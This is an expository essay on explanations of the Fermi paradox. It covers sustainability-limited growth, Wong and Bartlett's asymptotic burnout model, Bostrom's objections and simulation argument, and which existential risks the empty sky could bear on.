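Civilisations might also stay small because growth is dangerous. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that people who expect aliens to have filled the galaxy are wrong to assume that civilisations can keep growing exponentially. Human populations that do this often exhaust their resources, and Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island as a place where this probably contributed to a collapse. Other groups, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown more slowly. If aliens face similar limits, fast-growing civilisations collapse before they fill the galaxy, and slower ones have not reached us yet.

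A species that grew slowly would not necessarily have failed. Haqq-Misra and Baum think it could keep the ability to colonise space, and that humanity would be more likely to gain that ability if it first learnt to live sustainably. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) presents a gloomier version of the same idea, in which intelligent species either destroy themselves or are too busy saving their planets to do anything conspicuous.

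Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, try to explain why growth would end this way. They start from evidence that a city's wealth and energy use rise faster than its population. In the model they adopt, a population N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (Y/E)Nᵝ − (R/E)N

Here Y sets the resources available to the population, R is what it takes to maintain each person, and E is what it takes to add one. For cities, the exponent β is about 1.2. If β is above 1, a growing population would become infinite at a finite date, so the city must either innovate or collapse before then. Each innovation restarts the process with a larger population, and the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/Nᵝ⁻¹. With β at 1.2, a population 32 times larger has half as long.

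Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet connected by the internet behaves like a single city. Eventually crises come faster than people can innovate, and civilisation suffers "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which people see the danger and put stability and wellbeing ahead of growth, so they no longer aim to expand through space.

Bostrom had given five reasons for doubting that restraint could explain the absence of aliens:

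- Life on Earth has spread to almost every place that can support it, including hot springs on the sea floor and radioactive waste dumps.
- Humans have settled every part of the planet and keep a space station in orbit at vast expense.
- Most resources are in space, and a civilisation could use them for a larger population, supercomputers, giant temples or whatever else it valued.
- A civilisation that did not want to expand might change its mind after 50,000 years, which is too short a delay to matter.
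- Even if nearly all civilisations stayed at home forever, one that did not could fill the galaxy.

The last two are serious problems for the homeostatic awakening, because every civilisation would have to choose it and keep to that choice for millions of years. They are less effective against collapse, because if expansion always ruins civilisations, it doesn't matter how many want to expand.

However, colonising the galaxy does not require exponential growth. Settlers advancing one light year every thousand years would cross it in 100 million years. Over the second half of that period, their territory would at most quadruple, which is average growth of about 0.000003 per cent a year. Easter Island's history gives no reason to think that this is too fast. Slow-growing civilisations could explain the empty sky only if they expanded far more slowly than this or nearly always stopped.

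Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object in a published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, that a pattern in cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. It doesn't even hold for all cities. In India the exponent for crime is 0.87, so larger cities have less crime per person. A civilisation also contains many societies that can learn from one another's disasters, and when Babylon fell, its conquerors took over and reorganised much of what it had built. Jackson and Criado-Perez's objection requires only a non-negligible chance of continued growth, which is the same test Bostrom uses, and they do not claim that such growth is likely.

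Wong and Bartlett expect some people to survive a burnout and perhaps build cities again, so burnout would usually be a form of recurrent collapse, followed by many more attempts to reach maturity.

### Failures after maturity

A flawed realization can be very visible. If unconscious machines replaced people and turned the galaxy's asteroids into computers, nearly everything of value might be lost, but the machines would have passed the Great Filter. The wasteful race Bostrom describes, in which colonists burn up resources to get ahead of one another, would probably be among the most visible futures. The absence of aliens therefore gives us no reason to fear these outcomes in particular, and if many civilisations have reached our stage, it is evidence that such outcomes are rare.

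Other flawed realizations would produce little that we could detect. A small population might live miserably on a ruined planet and leave its powerful technology unused, or a technologically mature dictatorship might let nobody leave. To explain the empty sky, these outcomes would need a common cause, just as plateaus do.

Subsequent ruination can be a filter only if it happens quickly. Hanson argues that once an expansion is too large for any single disaster to destroy, only another expansion of similarly advanced life should stop it. If one colony died, others would resettle it. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that an entire galactic civilisation might have collapsed and left relics that nobody has noticed. This is hard to rule out if the relics are small, but a civilisation that had taken planets apart would leave the damage behind.

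Hostile aliens are the main cause of ruination that Bostrom mentions. If they explain the empty sky, we still have to explain why we can't see them. Hanson can imagine probes that hunt down other life, but finds it hard to see why they would not also colonise the systems they visited, since that would give them more probes and deny resources to their rivals.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom has another argument that most civilisations might fail to mature, and it makes no use of the empty sky. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), he argues that at least one of three claims is true:

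1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

He uses "posthuman stage" here to mean the stage at which a civilisation has most of the technological capabilities we can already show to be physically possible, which is close to technological maturity. He assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious.

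Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, g the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and n the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history up to the posthuman stage, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

fgn / (fgn + 1)

The number of simulations, n, could be enormous. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If one civilisation in a thousand became posthuman (f), one in a thousand of those was interested in running such simulations (g), and each of these ran a billion (n), fgn would be 1,000 and about 99.9 per cent of people like us would be simulated. Bostrom thinks that if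 we have no other evidence about whether we are simulated, our credence that we are should equal that fraction. We avoid this conclusion only if f or g is extremely small.

An extremely small f is very like a late filter. Both require that nearly every civilisation fails, which could result from extinction or a permanent plateau. But Bostrom reaches a small f by elimination, for anyone who rejects the other two claims, and his argument doesn't depend on astronomical observations. The end points also differ, because a civilisation that stayed at home and ran simulations would count towards f without having passed the Great Filter.

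The argument does not show which of the three claims is true, so it can't confirm that a late filter exists. And if we are simulated, the empty sky is weak evidence about real civilisations, since whoever runs the simulation could have left aliens out to save computing power.

### Which existential risks the absence of aliens could bear on

The absence of aliens can be evidence for a kind of failure only if that failure would leave the sky looking empty and could plausibly happen to almost every civilization.

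| Type of failure | Would it leave the sky looking empty? | Could it stop nearly every civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction through natural disaster | Yes | Very unlikely, because some would be lucky |
| Extinction through an invention | Yes, if no machines survive to expand | Possibly, because everyone can discover the same technology |
| Recurrent collapse | Yes | Only if the same cause returns almost every time |
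| Permanent plateau | Yes, unless people colonise space with modest technology | Only if something pushes almost every society towards it |
| Flawed realization that stays at home | Yes | Only with a similar common cause |
| Flawed realization that expands | No | Irrelevant, because we would probably see it |
| Subsequent ruination | Only if it comes before a large expansion | Nobody has suggested a convincing cause |

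Extinction caused by an invention is the best candidate for the Great Filter, followed by a plateau or a collapse that some technology makes almost inevitable. The absence of visible alien civilisations makes these failures more probable by an amount that depends on how many civilisations have reached our stage.

However, the empty sky gives us no reason to favor one of these candidates over another. Suppose a deadly invention that destroyed every civilization would certainly leave the sky empty, and so would a permanent dictatorship in every civilization. Someone who thought the invention was three times as likely as the dictatorship before observing the empty sky should still think so afterwards. Bostrom's expectation that a late filter would mean extinction, rather than very long survival at home, therefore has to rest on what we know about technology and societies on Earth.
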